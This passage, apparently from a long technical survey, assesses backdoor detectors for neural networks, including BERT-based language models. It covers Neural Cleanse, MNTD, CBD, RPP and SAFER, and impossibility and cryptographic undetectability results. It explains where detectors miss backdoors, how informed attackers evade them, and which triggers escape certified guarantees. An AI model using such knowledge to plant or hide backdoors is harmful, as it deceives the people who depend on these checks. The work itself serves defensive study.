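where the median deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. It flags a network if the index is above 2. The researchers proved that this can never happen with two classes. If the two triggers have sizes 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both are 40 away from it, so the index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40) = 0.67. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same result, so Neural Cleanse passes every two-class network, clean or backdoored.

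The researchers also trained one clean and one backdoored network for each of the eight combinations of four large architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Neural Cleanse judged both networks correctly for only one combination. It flagged both networks for two combinations and neither for the other five. One pair per combination is too few to estimate error rates, but these results show that the default threshold of 2 can't be trusted on networks of this kind.

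ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the network strongly towards one class. It then reconstructs a trigger from the most suspicious neurons and flags the network if that trigger works on more than 88% of images. The researchers tested it on two architectures and two datasets. When 11% of the training data was poisoned, the triggers worked more than 99% of the time, but ABS failed to detect the backdoors and gave scores close to those of clean networks. ABS assumes that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor, and the researchers suggest that this is true only at very high poisoning rates, such as 50%.

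### MNTD's threshold

MNTD, which classifies a network from its outputs on ten trained queries, failed in a different way. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* on 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, all with the VGG16 architecture and trained until they stopped improving.

MNTD's original paper does not specify how to judge a single network, so Ma and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the shadow models used to train the detector. They trained five detectors from different starting points, as the released code does, and took a majority vote.

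| Detector | Threshold | Median score of the test networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.74 | 4.87 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 13.27 |
| 4 | −2.62 | 6.77 |
| 5 | −4.29 | 8.51 |

The median test score was well above the threshold for all five detectors. Ma and colleagues report that scores were generally so high that MNTD would classify every test network as backdoored, including the clean ones. The vote was right 50% of the time, as expected when every network is flagged and half are clean. If the vote flagged all 20 clean networks, the 95% lower confidence limit on the false-positive rate would be 86%.

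The average AUC was 49.6%, but this figure is less informative about ordinary backdoors because Ma and colleagues designed the attack in the backdoored networks to avoid detection. This limitation doesn't apply to the false alarms, which occurred on clean networks.

The 2022 re-test found the same threshold failure with ordinary backdoors and networks trained as in MNTD's released code. The researchers trained five detectors for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10 and tested each on two collections of 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks. With the threshold at the shadow models' median score, accuracy was always between 49.8% and 52.5%, even though MNTD had good AUCs under these conditions.

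A good AUC and a useless threshold are compatible because the AUC depends only on how the test networks rank against one another. Suppose a detector's shadow models have a median score of −1, and six test networks get these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Test network | Score | Alarm at a threshold of −1? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 2 | Yes |
| Clean B | 3 | Yes |
| Clean C | 4 | Yes |
| Backdoored D | 6 | Yes |
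| Backdoored E | 7 | Yes |
| Backdoored F | 9 | Yes |

Every backdoored network scores higher than every clean one, so all nine pairs of a backdoored and a clean network are in the right order and the AUC is 1. But every clean network is also above the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 100%. Shifting all six scores by the same amount can change the false-positive rate at that threshold, but it leaves the AUC unchanged.

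A threshold of 5 would separate the two groups perfectly, but finding it requires the scores of other networks trained in the same way. MNTD's released code uses the median score of the test networks as its threshold, which works well when half of them are backdoored. A user who has downloaded only one network can't calculate that median. The error rates of about 16% estimated earlier for MNTD on CIFAR-10 therefore hold only if the user has a good threshold.

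### Well-trained clean networks

MNTD's ranking of networks depends on how long they have trained, and a better threshold can't fix a wrong ranking. Its clean shadow models are poor classifiers, while the networks a user downloads are usually much better trained. In the 2022 re-test, MNTD detected small-patch backdoors with an AUC of 96% when all the test networks had trained for four passes through the data. When the clean networks had eight passes and the backdoored ones still had four, the AUC fell to 50%. The test networks had the same architecture as the shadow models, so the extra training alone was enough to raise the clean networks' scores.

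That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two groups had different amounts of training. The researchers also trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG11 networks for 50 passes each. The AUC was 43%, which is consistent with guessing, as the standard error is about nine points. When the clean networks had 100 passes, the AUC fell to 13%, so clean networks usually scored higher than backdoored ones. MNTD seems to have learned partly to recognize well-trained networks. Several researchers worked on both re-tests, so a repeat by another group would be useful.

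### Attackers who know the detector

Designers who know how a detector works have produced backdoored models that it passes.

The evidence on MNTD is mixed. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* described how researchers tested detectors on backdoored image models before customizing the models for a new task. MNTD detected the larger BiT-M-RN50 models with high probability but missed most of the ResNet models. Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of the six backdoored models. Without MNTD's results on matching clean models, we can't tell how much its successes depended on the backdoor, because it might also have flagged clean BiT-M-RN50 models.

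Defenders can reply that retraining a detector on examples of a new attack will restore its performance. TrojAI planned for this by requiring official submissions to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of similar networks. There is some evidence that retraining helps. The organizers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the networks from the other two. One team's December detectors did badly on the February networks. After working with the February training set, the team produced detectors that did well on the February and August networks and reasonably well on the December ones.

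But retraining can also make a detector worse on older attacks. Another team's February detectors did well on that round's networks but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds, so a retrained detector needs testing on old attacks as well as new ones.

Retraining also requires labeled examples of the new attack. TrojAI's organizers supplied these with each round, and the first four image rounds each had at least 1,000 public networks. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't usually disclose their triggers or methods. A defender has no new examples to train on until they find a backdoored model by other means. The number of examples they then need depends on the network. For small classifiers of clothing images, the linear classifier with sorted weights reached an AUC above 0.95 after training on only 20 networks, but 20 versions of a large language model would be expensive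 to produce.

Even successful retraining of a detector does not help with models that users accepted earlier unless they scan those models again, and each new scan can raise more false alarms. The attacker can also adapt to the retrained detector, so one successful round of retraining is not evidence that the detector will catch the next attack.

### What a sealed test adds

A sealed test can expose a detector that has memorized its training examples. In the February 2021 round, three consecutive submissions from one team did very well on the public networks but poorly on both sealed sets. The team's next submission did worse on the public networks and better on the sealed ones. If the team had tested its detector only on the public networks, which it used for training, it would have preferred the earlier versions.

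Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned a detector to the sealed test set by trial and error. The holdout set was a check on this. In the February 2021 examples that Reese and colleagues examined, detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so such tuning was probably not a serious problem.

A round's public and sealed networks come from the same organizers and generally from similar training procedures, but a network downloaded from a stranger may not resemble either set. The organizers also built the networks before teams submitted detectors for that round, so none of the backdoors were designed to evade a particular submission. A team could therefore do very well on the leaderboard with a detector that an informed attacker could easily evade.

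The clean networks were also more accurate than many that users will encounter. Reese and colleagues say false positives were a major issue throughout the programme, often because a detector mistook ordinary classification errors for a backdoor. To reduce this confusion, the organizers made the networks as accurate as they could and released only those that met an accuracy standard. This makes the test a fairer measure of backdoor detection, but the published scores could understate the risk of a false alarm when a user's clean network is badly trained.

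Organizers of future competitions could fix some of this without revealing the sealed networks. They could require each team to submit a threshold with its detector, then publish the false-positive rate at that threshold on clean networks from several outside developers, including some poorly trained networks.

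## Detectors with proved error limits

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold from the ranked scores of known clean cases. This provably limits the false-positive rate for any detector, however its scores are distributed, whereas testing a published threshold on outside networks only gives the rate measured on that sample. The proof requires new clean cases to resemble the old ones in a precise sense, and most of the difficulties below come from that requirement.

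### Ranking a new score

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to more suspicious cases, and the user has its scores s₁, …, sₙ for n cases known to be clean. When a new case gets the score s, the user calculates

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p ≤ α, where α is the false-positive rate that the user can accept. With 19 clean scores, a new score above all of them gives p = 1/20, and one that ranks second gives p = 2/20.

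Now suppose the new case is clean too. The proof assumes that it is exchangeable with the other n, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, so their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If no scores tie, the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to n + 1. Its p is this rank divided by n + 1, so an alarm occurs only when the rank is at most α(n + 1). Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down,

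P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Ties can only raise p, so the limit still holds.

With n clean cases, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a user with too few clean cases never gets an alarm. A false-positive limit of 5% requires at least 19 clean cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. In the earlier example with one bad case in a thousand, about half of the alarms were real at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Collecting 999 clean inputs is easy, but most users can't obtain 999 clean networks trained like the suspect one.

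### One calibration set can be unlucky

The limit α applies to the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. The user has only one set and applies its threshold to every later case. With 19 clean scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19. If all of them happen to be low, the threshold is too low. The chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁹, which is 38% for x = 5%.

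In general, let k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. For scores without ties, the false-positive rate varies from one calibration set to the next according to a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This gives:

| Clean cases | α | Chance that the set's true rate exceeds α | Rate that 95% of sets stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 99 | 5% | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 48% | 6.2% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 37% | 0.30% |

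With more clean cases, the rate stays closer to α, but it is still slightly above α nearly half the time. A user who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than α has to calibrate at a stricter level.

### CBD and its shadow models

The certified backdoor detector in *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) was the first to apply this idea to whole networks with a guarantee on detection as well. It uses a single number per network, the local dominant probability (LDP). For each of the K classes, CBD takes one image that the network assigns to that class, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to 1,024 copies of it, and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over the K images, and the LDP is the largest average.

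In an invented example, a network with four classes assigns 85% of each image's noisy copies to the image's own class and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. Every class then averages 25%, the lowest LDP possible. If the network instead has a backdoor that targets class 4, and a faint trigger is enough to activate it, images of the other classes lie close to a region that the network assigns to class 4, and noise pushes some of their copies into it. If this happens to 40% of their copies, and all copies of the class 4 image stay in class 4, that class averages (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 55%. Real clean networks often have LDPs well above the minimum too, since strong noise alone can favour one class. In one test on SVHN, 40 clean networks had an average LDP of about 44%.

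To calibrate CBD, the defender trains clean shadow models with the same architecture as the suspect network. Xiang and colleagues used 100 for each of three datasets and 50 for TinyImageNet, far fewer than MNTD's 4,096. CBD also needs no backdoored examples. The shadow models learn from a small clean set (5,000 images for the three smaller datasets), so some perform poorly and have unusually high LDPs. These raise the threshold and make CBD miss backdoors, so the defender can treat a share β of the highest shadow-model LDPs as outliers and ignore them.

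This adjustment costs more than it may seem. At a nominal α of 5% with 100 shadow models, the theorem limits the average false-positive rate to 5.9% if the defender ignores no scores, but to 24.8% if β = 0.2. Adding shadow models hardly helps, because the limit for β = 0.2 approaches

α + (1 − α)β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%.

The first figure is above 5% because CBD's formula for p leaves out the 1 that the standard formula adds to the numerator. With ten shadow models, the standard formula can't give a p below 1/11, or 9.1%, so a detector using it would never raise an alarm at 5%. CBD can raise one, and its average limit with ten models and no outliers is 9.1%.

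Shadow models are not exchangeable with a downloaded network, which has usually been trained on much more data. Xiang and colleagues replace exchangeability with a one-sided assumption that shadow models tend to have higher LDPs than the clean networks under inspection. If so, the threshold is too high, which makes false alarms rarer. Their measurements support this assumption on all four datasets, but only for networks they trained themselves. That is a reason for caution, because extra training moved clean networks to the wrong side of MNTD's threshold.

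### When CBD is certain to raise an alarm

The detection guarantee depends on two properties of the attack. The first, Δ, is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the K images, measured as the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the original and triggered images. The second, π, is the trigger's robustness. For each triggered image, the network assigns some share of its noisy copies to the target class, and π is the lowest of these shares across the K images.

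The noisy copies of a clean image form the same cloud as those of its triggered version, shifted by at most Δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, such a shift can reduce the target's share from π to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. If this is higher than CBD's threshold τ, then each of the K images gives the target class a share above τ. Their average is above τ too, and CBD raises an alarm. Solving for Δ gives the condition

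Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time always causes an alarm if it is smaller than 1.64. For a trigger that survives 80% of the time, the limit is 0.84. The guarantee assumes no probability distribution over attacks, so it covers every backdoor that meets the condition, including the worst. The defender doesn't know Δ or π, but if CBD raises no alarm, the network contains no backdoor that meets the condition, apart from a small error in estimating shares from 1,024 copies.

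Xiang and colleagues tested this with 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks per dataset. Each trigger was a random faint pattern no larger than 0.75 that worked at least 90% of the time. They counted a detection only if CBD also named the right target class. The certified rate is the share of attacks that met the condition:

| Dataset | Detected | Certified | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
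| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the highest certified rates over all tested values of σ and β, so a defender who has to choose the values in advance may get lower rates. On the first three datasets, the best value of β was 0.2, for which the proved limit on false alarms is about 25%. The measured rates are encouragingly low, but the theorem does not guarantee rates that low.

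Results for better-known triggers are closer to what a defender could expect, because the experimenters set σ using only the shadow models. They trained 20 networks for each trigger and again used β = 0.2. The certified rate is in brackets:

| Dataset | Small square | Faint chessboard | Blended pattern | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) | 0% |
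| SVHN | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) | 25% |

CBD's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 25%, which is at the proved limit. With β = 0 the rate fell to zero, but CBD then detected only 50% of the small squares and 45% of the blended patterns.

### Triggers that the condition excludes

CBD's guarantee often excludes the simplest backdoors because their triggers are too large. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a black part of an image has size 3 in greyscale and about 5.2 in colour. A pattern that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.014 has size 0.75. The guarantee is therefore more likely to cover the pattern, which a person would never notice, than the patch, which a person could see at once. CBD does catch many patches in practice, but without a guarantee.

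The condition also excludes triggers that noise destroys, such as those of WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly in its own way. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that CBD can neither certify nor detect WaNet. They argue that such attacks are fragile, because WaNet's success rate dropped quickly and ordinary accuracy hardly changed when they averaged the network's votes over 1,024 noisy copies of each input. That is a reasonable answer for a user who runs every input this way, at 1,024 times the computation, but not for one who relies on CBD alone. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or several target classes.

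### Calibrating on inputs

A detector that judges inputs can have a much larger calibration set, and its user can afford to insure against an unlucky one. Xian and colleagues give the defender 1,000 clean inputs by default and a second setting, δ, the acceptable chance that the calibration set is misleading. They place the threshold so that the share of clean validation scores above it is

α − √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

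The theorem then limits the false-positive rate to at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that validation and future clean inputs come from the same distribution and that the scores are independent of one another.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a user who wants a limit of 5% has to set a threshold that only about 7 of the 1,000 clean inputs exceed. The margin is this wide because it holds for every α at once. For one α fixed in advance, the user could instead use the beta distribution to set a lower threshold, which about 39 clean inputs would exceed, and the detector would catch more triggered inputs. To guarantee a limit of 1% with the wider margin, the user would need more than 18,000 clean inputs.

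The score used in practice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average clean one, adjusted for how clean representations vary. As described, the procedure uses the same clean inputs to compute the average, the variation and the threshold. This weakens the proof, because inputs that helped to define the average tend to lie closer to it than new ones. Using half of the clean inputs for the score and half for the threshold would fix this. The effect may be small, since the measured false-positive rates followed the chosen α for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each averaged over ten runs.

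They also derive the rule with the highest detection rate, which requires much stronger assumptions. Clean inputs must follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ, the main network must be a linear classifier, and the trigger must add a fixed vector γ of known length to every input. Under these conditions, only one trigger is consistent with a given successfully backdoored classifier. A defender who receives the classifier can therefore work out γ, and with it the distribution of triggered inputs. The best score for an input z is the likelihood ratio, which ranks inputs in the same order as

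γᵀ Σ⁻¹ z.

If the trigger raises this score by three standard deviations, the best detection rates match those in the earlier example with two normal distributions. Deep networks don't meet these conditions, and Xian and colleagues use the result to motivate the practical score, not as a guarantee for it.

With the practical score, the AUC ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and from 0.71 to 0.99 on GTSRB. If clean and triggered scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to detecting about 19% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. The proved limit would still hold for that detector.

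### RPP and training images

If the attacker can only supply poisoned data, a defender can inspect the training images before training the final network. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others. It trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, adds noise to each image three times, and averages the largest change in any class's probability. A robust trigger should keep the prediction steady, so a low average makes an image suspicious.

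They calibrate on n = 100 clean images and prove that the false-positive rate is at most

α + 1/(n + 1),

which is about 6% for α = 5%. They write this as a limit for any given calibration set, but their own proof goes on to give the beta distribution, so it is a limit on the average. About one set in twenty would have a true rate above 10%.

The measured false-positive rates are much worse than that. Against a simple patch or chessboard-type trigger, they ranged from 1.2% to 23.9% on SVHN, 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10, 2.0% to 31.2% on TinyImageNet and 11.6% to 24.6% on a ten-class part of ImageNet. If the images were exchangeable, only about one calibration set in 50,000 would give a detector with a true false-positive rate above 20%. Chance can't explain these results, so the exchangeability assumption must have failed.

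The class mix is one likely cause. When the calibration images had the same imbalance as the training data, the false-positive rates on these four datasets were between 1.7% and 13.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the balance of the calibration set doesn't affect RPP's performance, but these rates suggest otherwise. The preliminary network may be another cause. It has trained on the images under inspection, but not on the calibration images if those are kept separate. That could make its predictions steadier on clean training images, which would then look suspicious.

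RPP's detection guarantee has a more basic problem. The theorem states that RPP is certain to detect a triggered image if the trigger's size is at least

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where p is the probability of the target class for the triggered image, ζ is an upper bound on its score, and q bounds how often noisy copies of the clean image get the target class. The proof runs in the wrong direction. It starts from a score no higher than ζ and deduces that the trigger must be at least this large. A guarantee would have to start from the trigger's size and deduce that the score is below the threshold. Consider a large trigger that noise easily disrupts: it can satisfy the inequality and still have a high score, which RPP treats as clean. If ζ is the threshold, as in the published algorithm, what the proof does establish is that RPP misses every trigger smaller than R.

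The rates that Lin and colleagues present as certification results are therefore best read as ordinary measurements. They are high, from 84.5% to 100% on the four datasets with triggers of size 0.8 or more. On CIFAR-10, RPP detected 89% to 99% of the poisoned images across ten kinds of attack when the classes were balanced, but only 42% to 83% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and uses a smaller trigger with more poisoned images. The detection rate was 99.7% with balanced classes and 46.5% at the 200-to-1 imbalance.

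### Limiting what gets through

When a bank uses a language model to approve loans, accepting a triggered input may do more harm than a false alarm. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to control the false acceptance rate without any known triggered inputs. Its introduction describes this rate as the share of triggered inputs that the detector accepts as clean, but its formal definition and theorem use the share of accepted inputs that carry a trigger.

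The fraction of accepted inputs that carry a trigger can be much lower than the fraction of triggered inputs that are accepted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs carry a trigger, and the detector accepts 760 clean inputs and 80 triggered ones. Triggered inputs make up 80/840 = 9.5% of what it accepts, which meets a limit of α = 10%, yet 40% of the attacks have succeeded. If only 50 of the 1,000 inputs carried a trigger, the detector could accept everything and still meet the limit. The guarantee therefore gives no protection when the fraction of triggered inputs is below α, as is normal for most services.

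SAFER processes inputs in batches and can use any existing score w. It estimates how common each score is among known clean inputs, ρ_c(w), and in the mixed batch, ρ_mix(w). If π_c is the share of the batch that is clean, the probability that an input with score w is clean is

L(w) = π_c ρ_c(w) / ρ_mix(w).

SAFER accepts inputs in order of decreasing L as long as the average of 1 − L over the accepted inputs stays at or below α. If α is 10% and four inputs have L values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, SAFER accepts the first three, which give an average of 4.7%. Adding the fourth would raise the average to 11%.

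To estimate π_c, SAFER counts the inputs in the batch that look cleaner than 90% of the known clean ones. A tenth of clean inputs should look this clean, so ten times the count estimates the number of clean inputs in the batch. The theorem assumes that no triggered input looks this clean. If some do, SAFER overestimates π_c and accepts too many inputs. The theorem also assumes smooth, bounded score distributions and a fixed mixture of clean and triggered inputs. Under these assumptions, the false acceptance rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks to zero as the calibration set and the batch grow. This term contains constants whose values are unknown, so the theorem gives no numerical limit for a batch of 1,000. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they know less about finite samples.

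In the main tests, a fifth of the inputs carried a trigger and α was 10%. The tests covered all 48 combinations of three text datasets, four attacks, two scores and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The measured rate was above 10% in 13 combinations, with a maximum of 11.7%. SAFER accepted between 92% and almost 100% of clean inputs with the better score, which uses internal activations, and between 56% and 96% with the Mahalanobis distance. In the combination with the 11.7% rate, SAFER accepted 91.6% of clean inputs, which means that it also accepted about half of all triggered inputs.

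### What each guarantee covers

None of these methods needs labeled examples of poisoned data, although SAFER needs an unlabeled batch that contains some.

| Guarantee | Error it limits | Population | Data needed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, false alarms | Average false-positive rate: 5.9% with β = 0, 24.8% with β = 0.2 (100 shadow models, α = 5%) | Clean networks that tend to score no higher than the shadow models | A few thousand clean images | Clean networks with unusually high LDPs |
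| CBD, detection | No misses | Backdoors with one small, noise-resistant trigger and one target | The same | Larger or more fragile triggers, several triggers or targets |
| Inference-stage framework of 2023 | False-positive rate at most α, with confidence 1 − δ | Inputs from the same distribution as the validation set | About 1,000 clean inputs | A change in the inputs, or using the same inputs to build the score |
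| RPP, false alarms | Average false-positive rate at most α + 1/(n + 1) | Clean training images exchangeable with the calibration images | 100 clean images | A different class mix, or a network trained on only one of the two groups |
| SAFER | Triggered share of accepted inputs, at most α in very large samples | Batches with a stable mixture | Clean inputs and a mixed batch | Triggered inputs that look very clean, or small samples |

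### Why false alarms are easier to limit

The ranking argument requires only clean cases, which a defender can collect. It holds even for a detector that doesn't work. For example, a program that gives every case a random score and flags the top 5% has a proved false-positive rate of 5%, but it detects only 5% of backdoors.

Something close to this happened when Hu and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis detector of Xian and colleagues on BERT, using a news-classification dataset and rare words as triggers. The detector accepted 95.2% of clean inputs, so its false-positive rate was 4.8%. But 20.8% of the inputs it accepted carried a trigger, which means it accepted nearly every triggered input in the test. Using the same score, SAFER accepted about 30% of triggered inputs but rejected 11.6% of clean ones. Hu and colleagues may not have run the competing detector with its best settings, but the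 result is fully compatible with that detector's guarantee.

The ranking argument can also limit misses if the defender has triggered inputs to rank. With 19 known triggered inputs, a threshold just below their lowest score limits the average miss rate to 5%. This holds only for new triggered inputs exchangeable with those 19, which in practice means inputs from the same attack. An attacker can deliberately break this assumption by switching to another trigger. Any proof about the detection rate needs some assumption about the triggered inputs, which is also why impossibility proofs concern missed backdoors and not false alarms.

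CBD avoids the problem by making assumptions about the trigger's size and robustness instead of its distribution. It is guaranteed to raise an alarm for any trigger within those limits, and none of the other methods here offers such a guarantee. But an attacker can exceed the limits, often just by using a visible patch. On GTSRB, 17 of the 20 small-square backdoors fell outside the certified region. CBD still caught most of those 17, but this is a measured detection rate with no guarantee behind it.

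## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

CBD's detection guarantee covers only some backdoors, and several proofs show that every detector must have limits. These proofs differ in how they define a backdoor and in what they allow the attacker and defender to do, so none rules out detection entirely. Other proofs describe cases in which a defender can detect a backdoor, or make it harmless without finding it.

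### The minimum error when an attacker poisons data

Pichler and colleagues consider an attacker who can replace training examples but has no control over the training procedure. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from a distribution P_b. The attacker replaces each of the N training examples with probability γ, so a poisoned training set consists of N draws from the mixture

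P₁ = (1 − γ)P₀ + γP_b.

The detector has to decide whether the training set was clean or poisoned, and both are equally likely. Its risk is the probability of a wrong decision, which is the average of its miss rate and its false-positive rate. Of the four detectors described earlier, type 0 has the trained weights and some extra clean examples, type 1 has the training data instead of the weights, type 2 also has P₀ itself, and type 3 has P_b as well.

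Even type 3 has a risk of at least ½ minus half the total variation distance between clean and poisoned training sets. For a single example, this distance is γ·TV(P₀, P_b), because P₁ differs from P₀ only in the share γ. Replacing the N clean draws one at a time with draws from P₁ adds at most this much each time. Therefore

risk ≥ ½ − (γN/2)·TV(P₀, P_b).

If the attacker replaces five examples on average (γN = 5) and the distance is 0.1, the risk is at least 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

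The bound places no limit on detection once γN·TV reaches 1, which happens easily. Gu and colleagues added about 6,000 poisoned images to their digit classifier's training data. The trigger lit up pixels that are always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so TV was 1. The bound therefore does not rule out detection of that backdoor by a defender who has the training data and knows the attack.

### For every detector there is an attack

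The main theorem concerns type 2, which has the training data and the exact clean distribution but no information about the attack. An attacker could trivially win by making P_b almost identical to P₀, so Pichler and colleagues require TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β. With β = 0.001, the two distributions hardly overlap.

Let |X| be the number of different examples that could possibly occur. A type 2 detector can keep its risk at or below α for every allowed pair of distributions only if

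N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/2α) ).

If |X| is infinite, no finite training set is large enough unless α = ½, which is the risk of a random guess. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate these minimum sizes:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum N |
|---|---|---|
| LISA traffic signs | 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |
| ImageNet | 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |
| CIFAR-10 | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
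| MNIST | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| MNIST in black and white | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | About 10²² | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | About 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | About 2 million | 10 |

MNIST has 70,000 images, which is too few for a detector of this kind. The requirement is modest only for Iris, where the unrounded formula gives about 59 examples and the dataset has 150.

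The result also applies to types 0 and 1, because they have less information. Extra clean examples don't help, since their number does not appear in the formula. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar bound for detectors that judge single inputs.

For every detector, there is some clean distribution and some attack that defeats it, but this does not mean that one attack defeats every detector. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of 100 examples, with β = 0.001. A type 3 detector can count the training examples in the region where poisoned ones fall. It will find about ten if the set is poisoned and hardly any if it is clean, so an alarm at three or more would be wrong only about once in a thousand decisions. The attacker defeats the detector by choosing the attack after the defender has fixed the detector, or by keeping the choice secret.

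### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem's proof, all possible examples are equally likely under P₀. The attacker secretly draws a long list of examples from P₀, then picks the poisoned examples at random from that list. Unless the attacker picks the same item twice, the poisoned training set has the same distribution as a clean one. Repeats become likely only when the number of picks approaches the square root of the list's length, just as 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely, even though there are 365 possible days.

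But the poisoned examples in this proof are ordinary clean examples, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on them to misbehave. The theorem requires P_b to be far from P₀, but it doesn't require the backdoor to work. A clean distribution in which every pixel pattern is equally likely is also very different from a distribution of photographs. The theorem therefore shows that a large distance between the distributions is not enough to make detection possible, but not that an attacker can hide a harmful backdoor in a traffic-sign network.

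Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which the attack causes harm. The task is to separate two clouds of points in the plane, and the detector projects the training data onto one fixed direction and tests whether the result looks normal. An attacker who knows the direction moves half of the 150 points and reverses their labels without changing the projected distribution. This changes the classifier's decision boundary, but the test does not detect the attack (p = 0.24). A detector using another direction could catch it, but the attacker could then adapt to that direction too.

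They also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. A type 2 detector can compare how often each example occurs with how often it should occur under P₀, and its risk is at most α if

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

With only ten possible examples, 10% poisoning, α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this condition requires about 26,500 training examples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller set might be enough.

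A third theorem links the problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether data come from a different source than known clean data. This task is learnable for a set of attacks if one algorithm, given enough clean examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every attack in the set. Pichler and colleagues prove that the task is learnable exactly when type 1 detectors can get as close as desired to the performance of type 3. For such a set, a defender who has the training data can detect backdoors almost as well without knowing the attack as with that knowledge. The theorem does not identify useful sets of this kind, and it doesn't cover type 0, which is usually the situation of someone who downloads a model.

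Pichler and colleagues state that their work "does not imply that backdoor detection cannot work in specific scenarios", and they cite existing successes. They conclude that a detector's designer must make assumptions about the data or the attack. CBD's limits on the trigger are one such assumption. Many other detectors rely on similar assumptions that their designers never state.

### Computational and statistical undetectability

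Cryptographers have proved two versions of the claim that a single method of planting backdoors defeats a whole class of tests.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of honestly trained and backdoored networks is close to zero. Every test then has a detection rate close to its false-positive rate, even with unlimited computing power.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can tell backdoored models from clean ones noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The distributions of clean and backdoored models may still be far apart.

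For example, suppose a program expands a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so the statistical distance between its output and truly random strings is almost 1. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether one produces a given string. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ seeds, and if the program is well designed, nobody knows a faster method that works.

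Proofs that a backdoor is computationally undetectable assume that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved efficiently. Researchers have long tried and failed to find efficient solutions, but nobody has proved that none exist.

### The cryptographic theorems

In Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the attacker trains the network and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the network gives a different answer. There are three main results:

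- For any classifier, no efficient test that can only query the network can find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ, assuming that secure digital signatures exist.
- For networks based on random Fourier features (a random first layer followed by a trained linear one), no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and training data, assuming that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard.
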